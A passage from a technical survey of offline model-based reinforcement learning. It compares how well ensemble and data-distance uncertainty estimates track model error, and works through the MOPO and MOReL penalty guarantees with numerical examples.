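Networks can also agree by coincidence. When two networks extrapolate differently, their prediction curves may still cross, and their disagreement is zero there, however wrong both are. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows this on a one-dimensional problem, where the disagreement has low points well away from any data. More networks make an exact crossing less likely, but low points can remain. A policy trained to keep its penalty small may end up at one of them, just as an unpenalized policy ends up where the model overestimates the return.

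*COMBO*, a later method by some of the same people as MOPO, reports that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate and led to poor performance in certain cases. So instead of using them, it lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar transitions generated by the model.

### How well ensemble estimates track real errors

Lu and colleagues used two tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper to measure how often this happens. In the *transfer test*, they trained models on one D4RL dataset, computed the estimates on other datasets that different policies had collected for the same robot, and compared each estimate with the squared error of the predicted next state.

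A new policy's rollouts may differ from anything in those datasets, so they also designed a *replay test*. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty, from four random seeds, and compared each policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and generated rollouts from them. For each step, they loaded the imagined state and action into the simulator and recorded the true next state. They could load almost any imagined state, although they had to clip extreme values to between −10 and 10.

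The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the true error, averaged over all datasets and 12 seeds. A correlation of 1 means the estimate ranks transitions in the same order as their true error, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
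| Largest difference of means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation has or ties for the highest correlation in every column, though its lead over the MOPO and MOReL estimates is small. MOPO's estimate comes surprisingly close, considering that it ignores disagreement. These robots have no aleatoric uncertainty, so the predicted noise probably reflects how badly a network fitted the data in each region. That explanation would not apply in an environment with real noise.

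On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation falls from 0.82 in the transfer test to 0.61 in the replay test, so the estimate is less reliable on the transitions it is supposed to identify. Hopper shows no such drop, possibly because its episodes end when it falls, which cuts off the most extreme rollouts. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early.

Even 0.61 may be optimistic for a penalized policy. The policies in the replay test trained without a penalty, so they had no incentive to seek regions where the networks agree but are wrong. A policy penalized using the estimate for a million training steps may have found such regions.

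When an algorithm subtracts the estimate from the reward, the estimate's size matters as well as its ranking of transitions. Lu and colleagues therefore also report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely the estimate and the model's actual error follow a straight line. For the ensemble standard deviation it was lower, between 0.52 and 0.64. MOPO's estimate ranks transitions fairly well but bunches many of them near its upper end, so the penalty is nearly the same for a large error as for a much larger one. With the ensemble variance, by contrast, most values are small and a few are very large.

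The result also depends on how error is measured. Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer test, measuring error by how low a probability the model assigned to the true next state. The rank correlation for the ensemble standard deviation rose to 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Hopper. But this error measure and the ensemble standard deviation both depend on the networks' predicted noise, which explains some of the agreement.

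### Errors come in spikes

Lu and colleagues plotted the error at each step of the replayed rollouts. The median error over 30,000 rollouts mostly rose with the step number, but in individual rollouts the error stayed small for long stretches, then spiked and often fell back.

This is consistent with the compounding described in the previous section, because the replay test restarts the simulator from the imagined state at every step and so measures only the new error, not the accumulated distance from the trajectory the robot would really have followed. After a spike, the rollout may reach a state where the model predicts well again, though the real robot would by then be in a different state. The imagined transition is still useful for training, since it correctly describes what would happen from the imagined state.

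An estimate can therefore be useful even if it only identifies the spikes. Lu and colleagues labelled the transitions with the largest errors as spikes and measured how well each estimate identified them. They repeated the test for the transitions whose state and action lay farthest from any recorded pair. The table shows the results for the ensemble standard deviation.

| Transitions labelled | AUC, largest errors | AUC, farthest from the data | Average precision, largest errors | Average precision, random guessing |
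|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | about 0.10 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | about 0.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | about 0.01 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled transition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so random estimates would score 0.5. Average precision is the share of flagged transitions that carry the label, averaged over thresholds. The ensemble detects wrong dynamics better than it detects distance from the data, although the difference nearly disappears for the most extreme 1%. For the top 1% of errors, about three in four flagged transitions are false alarms, so a method that discards every flagged transition would lose a lot of accurate data.

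### A low penalty does not mean the policy is near the data

In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues found that the model's error did not always increase with distance from the data. The model predicted the wrong next state at a point where the imagined state and action closely resembled recorded ones, and the correct next state at another point where they were far from the data.

A policy with a low penalty may therefore be well outside the support of the data. Suppose the walker's networks all learn from upright data how torque accelerates a joint, and the same rule holds when the walker leans 40 degrees. Their predictions for the lean will agree, so the penalty will be small and will do little to discourage leaning. Model-free methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions would discourage it. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may owe some of their success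 to such unfamiliar but accurately predicted transitions.

An ensemble penalty does not ensure that the policy stays close to the data. This is an advantage if the only aim is a high return, but a problem if the policy must stay close for another reason, such as a safety review that covered only the recorded conditions. In that case, the designer would need to measure closeness to the data separately.

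### Measuring closeness to the data directly

The simplest way is to search the log. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, join the imagined state, action and next state into one long vector, find a near neighbour among the recorded transitions, and set

$$u(s,a,s') = \log\big(\lVert (s,a,s') - \text{neighbour} \rVert + 1\big).$$

The natural logarithm of one plus the distance is 0.10 for a distance of 0.1, 1.39 for a distance of 3 and 3.43 for a distance of 30. The logarithm comes from a standard density estimate, in which the recorded data count as dense around a point if its neighbours are close.

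Because the vector includes the next state, this estimate can catch errors that plain state-action distance misses. If the state and action are familiar but the predicted next state is absurd, the whole vector will be far from any recorded one. The estimate will also penalize unfamiliar transitions that the model predicts correctly. Qiao and colleagues present it as an estimate of how far the model departs from the true dynamics, but they substitute the recorded dynamics for the true ones and define the recorded dynamics as zero wherever there are no data. Outside the support, the estimate therefore measures distance from the recorded data.

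Qiao and colleagues report more accurate uncertainty estimates and better D4RL scores after replacing the ensemble estimates in MOPO and a modified MOReL with estimates based on a search of the recorded data. Their method has no uncertainty network to train, so poor training can't affect the estimate. They still use an ensemble to make the predictions, however, and they must search as many as two million recorded transitions for each imagined one. They run the search on graphics processors with FAISS, a library built for this purpose.

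The result of any such search depends on the distance chosen. A Walker2d transition without its reward has 40 numbers, and if joint speeds vary over a wider range than joint angles, the speeds will dominate. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distance instead. Their model has an encoder, which compresses a state and action into a short code $z$, and a decoder, which predicts the next state from the code. Straight-line distance between codes is unreliable because the codes can contain sharp breaks. They instead measure how much the decoder's output changes along a path from one code to another, and take the shortest such path. For a small step $dz$, the squared length is

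$$dz^{\top}\big(J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma\big)\,dz,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the matrices of derivatives of the decoder's predicted mean and standard deviation. Two situations are close if one can move between them while the predicted outcome hardly changes. The uncertainty estimate is the average distance to the $k$ nearest recorded pairs.

The full version, called GELATO, adds several decoders to capture epistemic uncertainty and a separate component for randomness in the environment. Tennenholtz and Mannor report clear gains over ensemble penalties on robot control and simulated driving, mainly in tasks where the learned distance differs from the straight-line one. Even with their approximations, the method needs considerable computation, because finding a shortest path on a curved surface is itself an optimization problem. Qiao and colleagues object to this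 computation and to the complicated implementation. The learned distance also depends on the decoder, which has to extrapolate outside the data like any other network.

Suh and colleagues avoid searching the log at all. They start from a smoothed squared distance to the recorded points $x_i$,

$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + C,$$

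where $x$ is a state-action pair, $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing and $C$ keeps the result positive. Up to a constant, this equals $-\sigma^2$ times the log density of the data after adding Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. A planner that improves its actions by following gradients needs only the gradient of that log density, called the *score*. A network can learn the score by *denoising*, the training method behind diffusion image generators: add noise to a recorded point and train the network to predict the direction back.

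Unlike ensemble disagreement, the distance to the nearest recorded point gives a bound on the model's error. If the error changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, then the error at $x$ is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus $L_e$ times the distance to that point. For example, if the error at the recorded point is 0.01, $L_e = 0.5$ and the distance is 0.2, the bound is 0.11. $L_e$ can be estimated from pairs of recorded points, but the estimate will be too low if the error rises more steeply outside the data. The bound also requires the exact distance, and the learned score only approximates the gradient of that distance.

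Suh and colleagues tested the method by swinging up a pole on a cart over 60 steps. Plans made without a penalty left the region covered by the data, while plans made with the score stayed inside it. With an ensemble penalty, a gradient-based planner did worse than one that tried random variations. They attribute this to low points in the ensemble's disagreement away from the data. They also ran the method on D4RL, on a task with images as actions, and on a real robot pushing a box. The method doesn't fit the base procedure unchanged, because the score is a direction and both a reward penalty and a stopping threshold require a number.

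*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) estimates where the model is unreliable with a single extra network instead of a large ensemble. Exploration methods in online training often add a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions. *Anti-exploration* reverses the sign, so that unfamiliar actions lower the value. Its method, MoMo, measures familiarity with a Morse network, whose output is close to 1 for inputs like its training data and falls toward 0 elsewhere. Because this scale is fixed, the same settings can work across the tasks in a domain, whereas ensemble estimates can differ widely in scale even between similar tasks. The model-based version of MoMo beat earlier methods on most of the D4RL datasets tested, but it also constrains the policy and cuts off rollouts that stray too far from the data, so its scores cannot be attributed to the familiarity estimate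 alone.

### Energy-based transition models

Fang and colleagues build the reliability estimate into the dynamics model. Their network takes a state, an action and a candidate next state, and outputs an *energy* $E(s,a,s')$ that should be low for plausible combinations. The probability of a next state is proportional to $e^{-E}$. To make a prediction, the algorithm starts from a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts it toward lower energy, adding a little random noise. If the energy is still high at the end, even the best next state it found is implausible, and the state and action are probably outside the support of the training data.

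Training lowers the energy of each recorded next state relative to 20 false ones. Random noise makes poor false examples because the network can easily reject a random list of joint angles and speeds without learning where the data ends. Fang and colleagues therefore compress the real next state to 5 or 10 numbers, perturb those, and expand them again. This gives false next states that look like possible robot postures but don't follow from the given state and action.

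On HalfCheetah medium, the energy had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the true prediction error, compared with 0.52 for the ensemble in the replay test. However, the energy's test was easier. It mixed ordinary held-out transitions with ones that Fang and colleagues had corrupted with noise, and neither kind came from a policy that had learned to exploit the model.

The method's average D4RL score was 80.8, against 80.0 for MOBILE, a strong ensemble-based method from 2023. Such a small gap over five seeds is weak evidence that the method is better, especially as the MOBILE scores come from the MOBILE paper. The preprint is also unfinished, with a blank where its conclusion should state the improvement.

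Its ablations are more informative, because the method still uses an ensemble penalty, based on how much value estimates vary across five energy models. On Hopper medium, the full method scored 107.0, compared with 93.5 without the energy threshold and 69.3 without the ensemble penalty. The ordering was the same on the other two robots. The energy threshold therefore improved the results but did not make the ensemble penalty unnecessary.

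Training one energy model took 5 to 7 hours, and each prediction took 5 to 6 times as long as with a standard network. Fang and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating rollouts takes only about a tenth of policy training time. If that tenth was measured with standard networks, the slower predictions would lengthen policy training by 40 to 50%.

### Checking an estimate and choosing the ensemble size

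A method can get a good final score even if its error estimate is inaccurate, so the estimate needs a separate check. A designer can do this by imitating the transfer test. If several policies produced the log, the designer can train the model without one policy's data and test it on that data. If only one policy did, the designer can hold out a whole region instead, such as the fastest tenth of the walker's strides. The designer can then compute the rank correlation between estimated and actual error, along with the AUC and average precision for detecting the largest 5% of errors.

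Transitions with large errors and small uncertainty estimates are worth examining separately, because the ensemble members agree on a wrong answer there. If a fifth of the worst errors have estimates below the median, any penalty weight large enough to discourage those transitions will also penalize most of the accurate ones. Running the same test with distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair provides a useful baseline. If an ensemble does no better than this baseline, its uncertainty estimates don't justify the extra computation, though the ensemble may still improve the predictions.

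The correlation on held-out data is probably an upper limit on how well the estimate tracks model error during policy training, because the correlation fell so far on HalfCheetah when the data came from exploitative policies. With a simulator, one can repeat the replay test on unpenalized policies and then on a policy trained with the penalty. If the correlation is much lower for the penalized policy, that policy has learned to exploit the estimate.

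The usual number of networks in an ensemble is a convention. MBPO trained seven and used the five with the lowest validation error, and later methods copied it without much discussion. MOPO generates transitions with five but computes its penalty from all seven, while MOReL uses four for both. Lu and colleagues found that the best number depended on the robot, the data and the uncertainty estimate, and that adding networks sometimes weakened the correlation between the estimate and the model's actual error.

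Adding networks also raises some uncertainty estimates. If the networks' predicted means follow a normal distribution, the largest difference between any two of them averages 2.33 standard deviations with five networks and 3.08 with ten. Doubling the ensemble from five to ten would therefore raise MOReL's estimate by about a third, even though the model is no less accurate. The standard deviation of the means would rise by only about a tenth. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* proves a related result for a method that samples $N$ models from a larger pool and averages over the $k$ least favourable ones. With $k$ fixed, increasing $N$ never raises the expected value estimates. For such methods, the ensemble size partly determines how conservative the policy is, so changing it means retuning the penalty weight.

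A practical approach is to train about ten networks once, then compute the ensemble standard deviation from random subsets of three, five and seven networks and from the full set, running the checks on each. If the correlation stops improving at five, the remaining networks only add computation. If it is still low with the full set, the networks probably share the same errors, and a measure of distance to the data is more likely to help than more networks.

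## Penalizing uncertain transitions

An uncertainty estimate affects the policy only once the algorithm penalizes uncertainty. In 2020, two groups proposed such penalties and proved guarantees for them. MOPO subtracts the estimate from the reward at every imagined step, while MOReL ends the imagined episode in a bad state as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Both proofs concern a *pessimistic MDP*, the learned model altered so that a policy's return in it is an exact or approximate lower bound on the policy's true return. A policy that scores well in this model should therefore also score well on the real robot.

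### From model error to lost return

Yu and colleagues begin by converting model error into units of return. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the true expected discounted return of a policy and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ for its return in the model, with the same reward function in both. Now imagine an episode that runs in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on, and call its expected return $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model return as $j$ grows, so

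$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi) = (W_1-W_0)+(W_2-W_1)+(W_3-W_2)+\dots$$

The episodes behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both reach the state $s_j$ inside the model and take the same action there. One then draws its next state from the true dynamics $T$ and the other from the learned dynamics $\hat T$, and both continue in the real environment. If $V(s')$ is the true expected return from $s'$ onward, the transition changes the return by a discounted amount of

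$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')].$$

Adding up all the steps gives the *telescoping lemma*:

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi) = \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the model makes one mistake, at the first step, that puts the walker in a state worth 10 more than the real next state. The model then overstates the return by 9.9. A mistake worth 0.1 at every step also adds up to 9.9.

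The lemma is exact, and its states come from the model's own rollouts, which the algorithm can generate freely. Each term compares the model with the real dynamics, starting from a state the model generated, as the replay test in the previous section did. The obstacle to using the lemma is that an offline algorithm doesn't know $V$, the true value function.

### Replacing the unknown values with a distance

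To remove $V$, Yu and colleagues bound $G$ by a constant times a distance between the predicted and true distributions over next states:

$$|G(s,a)| \le c\; d\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big).$$

They offer several distances, of which two matter most here.

- The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, every value lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and that upper limit serves as $c$. If rewards can be as low as $-r_{\max}$, the range of values doubles and so does $c$.
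- With the Wasserstein distance, $c$ is $L_v$, the most that the true value can change per unit of distance between states. For deterministic dynamics this distance is simply how far the predicted next state is from the real one.

Yu and colleagues prefer total variation by default because it assumes only that rewards are bounded. But it doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. If the dynamics are deterministic, a prediction that misses by a millimetre has a total variation distance of 1, the same as one that misses by a metre. A Gaussian prediction also has a distance of 1, however narrow it is. This version of the bound therefore can't distinguish good predictions from bad ones on D4RL's locomotion robots, which are deterministic.

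The Wasserstein version does separate them, but it depends on the constant $L_v$, which Yu and colleagues concede is generally impossible to verify. This constant could be very large for a walking robot, because two nearly identical postures may lie on either side of the point beyond which the robot can't recover its balance, with one worth 90 and the other 5.

### The penalized reward and its guarantee

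The true dynamics also appear in the distance, so the theory needs one more ingredient. Yu and colleagues call $u(s,a)$ an *admissible error estimator* if it is at least as large as the distance between $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$ at every state and action, including those outside the data. Given such an estimator, set $\lambda = \gamma c$ and train on the penalized reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

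The lower bound then follows from the lemma in two steps:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r-\gamma G\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r-\gamma |G|\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r-\lambda u\big)\Big].$$

The last expression is the policy's return in the penalized model. The penalty changes only step 4 of the base procedure, where the algorithm now stores each imagined transition with the lowered reward. If the model also predicts the reward, the estimator has to cover reward errors too, which the theory allows by treating the reward as one more number in the next state.

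Let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy meets in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the penalty lowers the score of $\pi$ by $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$, and the model may already underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to the same amount.

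The inequality describes a tradeoff between the gain and the risk of leaving the data. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

| Comparison policy | True return | $2\lambda\varepsilon_u$ | Guaranteed return of $\hat\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Moderate departure from the data | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Large departure from the data | 80 | 50 | 30 |

All three bounds in the table hold at once, so the true return of $\hat\pi$ is at least 48. The designer doesn't have to decide how far from the data to go, because maximizing the penalized return guarantees the highest of these bounds. If a better model cut the penalty in the last row from 50 to 20, the guarantee would rise to 60.

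Unlike Ross and Bagnell's bound for planning without a penalty, this bound has no factor for how far the learned policy departs from the data. The only uncertainty that matters is the comparison policy's, which should be small if that policy is the behaviour policy. The improvement depends entirely on $u$ being admissible. If $u$ is too small at even one attractive state, the policy may go there and the inequality fails.

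### Halting at unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar guarantee by classifying state-action pairs as known or unknown. Its *unknown state-action detector* marks a pair as known if it can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is at most $\alpha$, and as unknown otherwise, even if the model is accurate there.

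They then add an artificial state called HALT. When the policy takes an unknown action, the model moves it to HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Known state-action pairs keep their predicted next states and full rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=1$, the discounted penalties from entering HALT total 99, and the policy also loses any reward it could still have earned.

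Their Theorem 1 sets $\kappa$ to $R$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. Write $\eta_p(\pi)$ for the return in this altered model. Leaving out a term for errors in the distribution of start states, the theorem is

$$\eta(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,\tau(\pi)}\big] \;\le\; \eta_p(\pi) \;\le\; \eta(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

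Here $\tau(\pi)$ is the *hitting time*, the step at which the policy first enters the unknown region when it runs in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. The right inequality limits how far the altered model can overstate a policy's return, and the left limits how far it can understate it. The limit on overstatement has the same source as MOPO's bound, an error of $\alpha$ at every step multiplied by the full range of possible values.

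Applying the first to the learned policy and the second to the best possible policy $\pi^*$ bounds how much the learned policy loses by comparison. With perfect planning, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,\tau(\pi^*)}\big].$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, the second term depends on the hitting time as follows.

| When the best policy first enters the unknown region | Second term |
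|---|---|
| Step 10 | 181 |
| Step 100 | 73 |
| Step 300 | 9.8 |
| Step 10 in one episode out of ten, otherwise never | 18 |
| Never | 0 |

A walker therefore loses little if its best gait leaves the known region only after several hundred steps. If the best gait begins with an unfamiliar kick, the bound gives no useful guarantee. More data of the same kind reduces $\alpha$ toward zero but may leave this second term unchanged.

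Some loss of this sort is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the best policy spends a small share of its discounted time on state-action pairs missing from the data, and every offline algorithm loses return as a result. They describe their upper and lower bounds on the loss as matching up to logarithmic factors, but the bounds can still be far apart at $\gamma=0.99$. If the best policy spends about 0.2% of its discounted time on missing pairs, the lower bound is 1.2 and the upper bound is 43.

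### The guarantees in numbers

The model-error term is more troublesome in practice because it is present even if the best policy never leaves the known region. The table evaluates $2\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $R=1$ and a model error of $\alpha=0.01$.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Error term | $\alpha$ needed to bring the term down to a tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
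| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 0.00005 |

At the usual discount of 0.99, a total variation error of 1% gives a term of 198. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The term appears twice in the bound on the learned policy's loss, for a total of 396.

With MOPO's constants and rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. If the estimator returns 0.01 everywhere, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. The total uncertainty $\varepsilon_u$ is then 1, and $2\lambda\varepsilon_u$ is again 198.

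Both bounds are loose because they allow for the worst possible error at every step of the episode, one that moves the robot from the best state to the worst. Most real errors put the robot in a state worth about as much as the right one. The penalty may still rank policies sensibly, so the algorithm can work well even when the bound is loose. But the theorem can't explain why the algorithm works at settings where the bound guarantees nothing.

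### The penalties that people actually use

Neither theorem covers the method used in its paper's experiments. MOPO's implementation multiplies the largest predicted deviation by a user-chosen $\lambda$, and MOReL's compares the largest difference between means with a user-chosen threshold. No one computes $\alpha$ or proves that $u$ is admissible, and neither condition would hold for the ensemble in the previous section whose five networks agreed on a wrong answer.

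Yu and colleagues write that MOPO's error estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they consider designing intervals with strong guarantees beyond the scope of their work. They advise a larger $\lambda$ where the estimator is too low and a smaller one where it is too high. They also tested the model's actual error as the penalty, which is possible only in a simulator. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the actual error led to a return 9% higher than the estimator did (6,984 against 6,406). On a task that rewards HalfCheetah for jumping, though the log contains only running, the estimator did slightly better (4,017 against 3,819). A more accurate estimate would apparently have helped little on these two tasks, although the test still did not use the exact penalty in the theorem, which also fixes $\lambda$.

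The gap between theory and implementation was the main complaint in the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One reviewer described a "vast chasm between the theory and the actual MOPO" and argued that, without the theory, the method was a regularizer that happened to work. Another pointed out that MOPO penalizes predicted noise, which should be zero on deterministic robots, while the danger comes from missing data. This reviewer thought MOPO's advantage over MBPO meant that either something other than the stated theory was helping or the benchmarks were poor tests of offline learning. The reviewer also attributed the bound's looseness to its maximum over all possible value functions, and suggested analyzing how model errors affect the actual value function.

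After the rebuttal, three of the four reviewers still mentioned the gap between theory and practice. One added that disagreement is easy to measure for joint angles and speeds, where ordinary distance is meaningful, but not for predicted camera images. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) nonetheless reports that the reviewers all viewed the paper positively, including its theoretical motivation.

The evidence that MOReL's heuristic works is more direct. Kidambi and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots with data from partly trained policies, tracking each policy's return in the altered model and in the real simulator throughout training. The two returns moved closely together, and the return in the altered model never substantially exceeded the real one, which is the behaviour the theorem was meant to guarantee. The experiments don't establish that the same threshold would work on other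 data.

### A choice between two paths

The effect of $\lambda$ is easiest to see in a single choice. The model predicts that a familiar path earns 1 per step, with no uncertainty. It predicts that an unfamiliar path earns 1.5 per step, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The penalized reward of the unfamiliar path is $1.5 - 0.8\lambda$, which equals 1 when

$$\lambda = \frac{1.5-1}{0.8} = 0.625.$$

The policy takes the unfamiliar path below 0.625 and stays on the familiar one above it. The log doesn't contain the information needed to determine how much reward this choice loses.

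| | Unfamiliar path truly earns 1.5 | Unfamiliar path truly earns 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below 0.625: takes the unfamiliar path | gains 0.5 per step | loses 0.8 per step |
| $\lambda$ above 0.625: stays on the familiar path | misses 0.5 per step | avoids a loss of 0.8 per step |

With a discount of 0.99, the half point per step adds up to 50 over an episode and the 0.8 adds up to 80. If these were the only two possibilities, the unfamiliar path would be worth taking whenever the probability that it truly earns 1.5 exceeded 62%. Neither $u$ nor $\lambda$ represents that probability. $u$ measures how much the networks disagree, and the penalty lowers the reward for any disagreement. This is partly justified because policy optimization disproportionately selects paths that the model overrates.

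If the familiar path also had some uncertainty, say 0.1, the preference would flip at $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$ instead, because only the difference in uncertainty matters. Adding the same amount to every uncertainty estimate therefore wouldn't change the choice. With the theoretical value of $\lambda = 99$, the policy would avoid the unfamiliar path unless its uncertainty was below about 0.005.

At such large weights, the penalty acts much like a rule against leaving the region the data covers, and the reward only decides between paths within it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing reward while staying within the support of the data in the long run. The paper lists MOPO and MOReL among the algorithms the result covers.

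A pessimistic algorithm can succeed even when it is trained with the wrong reward. In a grid-world example from Li and colleagues, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded trajectories that touch lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner heads for the key even if every reward in the log is zero, random or reversed in sign, because the data continue longest there. In the same example, simply imitating the log fails. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in five model-free algorithms on dozens of datasets, including D4RL's Hopper.

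A heavily penalized policy may therefore do well because the log mostly contains sensible behaviour, whether or not the penalty measures model error accurately. But Li and colleagues warn that if staying within the data leads to bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce a good policy. An ensemble penalty also stops constraining the policy wherever the networks agree, as in the earlier example of the 40-degree lean.

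### Soft penalties and halting

Unlike MOReL's rule, a soft penalty lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues see as an advantage. The two methods also differ below the threshold, where MOReL applies no penalty. The following comparison of three plans uses $\gamma = 0.99$, a soft penalty of $\lambda=1$, and a halting threshold of 0.5 with $\kappa=1$.

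| Plan | Soft penalty | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on a familiar path that earns 1 per step | 100 | 100 |
| Cross an unfamiliar gap for three steps (reward 1, uncertainty 0.8), then earn 1.5 per step in familiar states | 146 | −98 |
| Follow a half-familiar path forever (reward 1.3, uncertainty 0.4) | 90 | 130 |

The soft penalty favours the crossing and rejects the half-familiar path. Halting produces exactly the opposite order.

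Which penalty is right depends on what the uncertainty represents. If the three steps across the gap carry a real chance of a fall, the soft penalty is far too lenient. It subtracts only 0.8 per step, but a fall loses the robot all the reward from the rest of the episode. MOPO's theoretical $\lambda$ avoids this problem because its constant is the full range of values. With that $\lambda$, the penalty for a completely wrong prediction, with a total variation distance of 1, is 99, which is similar to what the robot loses by entering HALT. Tuning $\lambda$ down to a workable size is what makes the penalty lenient.

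Halting has the opposite weakness. If the threshold is 0.5, a transition with an uncertainty of 0.49 gets no penalty, while one with an uncertainty of 0.51 sends the rollout to a bad state. Training can therefore favor transitions just below the threshold, where model errors may still be large enough to exploit, and a small change in the threshold can produce a completely different policy. A designer could combine the two methods by penalizing moderate uncertainty and halting at extreme uncertainty. The next section covers methods that stop the rollout without sending it to a bad state.

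### Penalizing the value target

Both rules penalize disagreement about the next state, but the telescoping lemma shows that only disagreement about that state's value affects the return. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) addresses this with a method called MOBILE. Its "ideal" uncertainty is the Bellman error, which is the error that the learned dynamics cause in the target of the Q-update. Sun and colleagues find that MOPO's measures bound this error only loosely.

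MOBILE asks each network for the value of what comes next. For network $i$, let

$$q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T_i(s,a),\; a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The spread of these numbers across the ensemble is the uncertainty, and the algorithm subtracts it from the target of the Q-update:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - \lambda\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}\big(q_1,\dots,q_N\big).$$

Suppose five networks disagree widely about where the walker's torso will be, but the values of their predicted states are 80.0, 80.2, 79.9, 80.1 and 79.8. The standard deviation is 0.14, so the penalty is tiny, whereas MOReL might halt there. At another input, the predicted states are almost the same, except that one network predicts the foot will land slightly too late, which leads to a fall. The values are 80, 80, 80, 80 and 20, and their standard deviation is 24, but a penalty based on disagreement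 about states would be small.

This is close to what the NeurIPS reviewer had asked for in 2020, a measure that depends on the value function in use rather than the worst possible one. Sun and colleagues report that their estimate is significantly closer to the true Bellman error than those of the methods they compared it with. However, the penalty now depends on Q-values that come from the same training run and can be badly wrong outside the data. If $Q$ is flat there, all the $q_i$ are equal and the penalty disappears, even if the predicted states differ widely.

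*VIPO*, another model-based method, is motivated by the concern that such heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. It uses value estimates earlier, when training the dynamics model. Training fits the model to the recorded transitions and also reduces the inconsistency between values learned directly from the data and values computed through the model. This is meant to make the model more accurate where errors affect the return, so that the method relies less on detecting errors afterwards.

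### Training against an adversarial model

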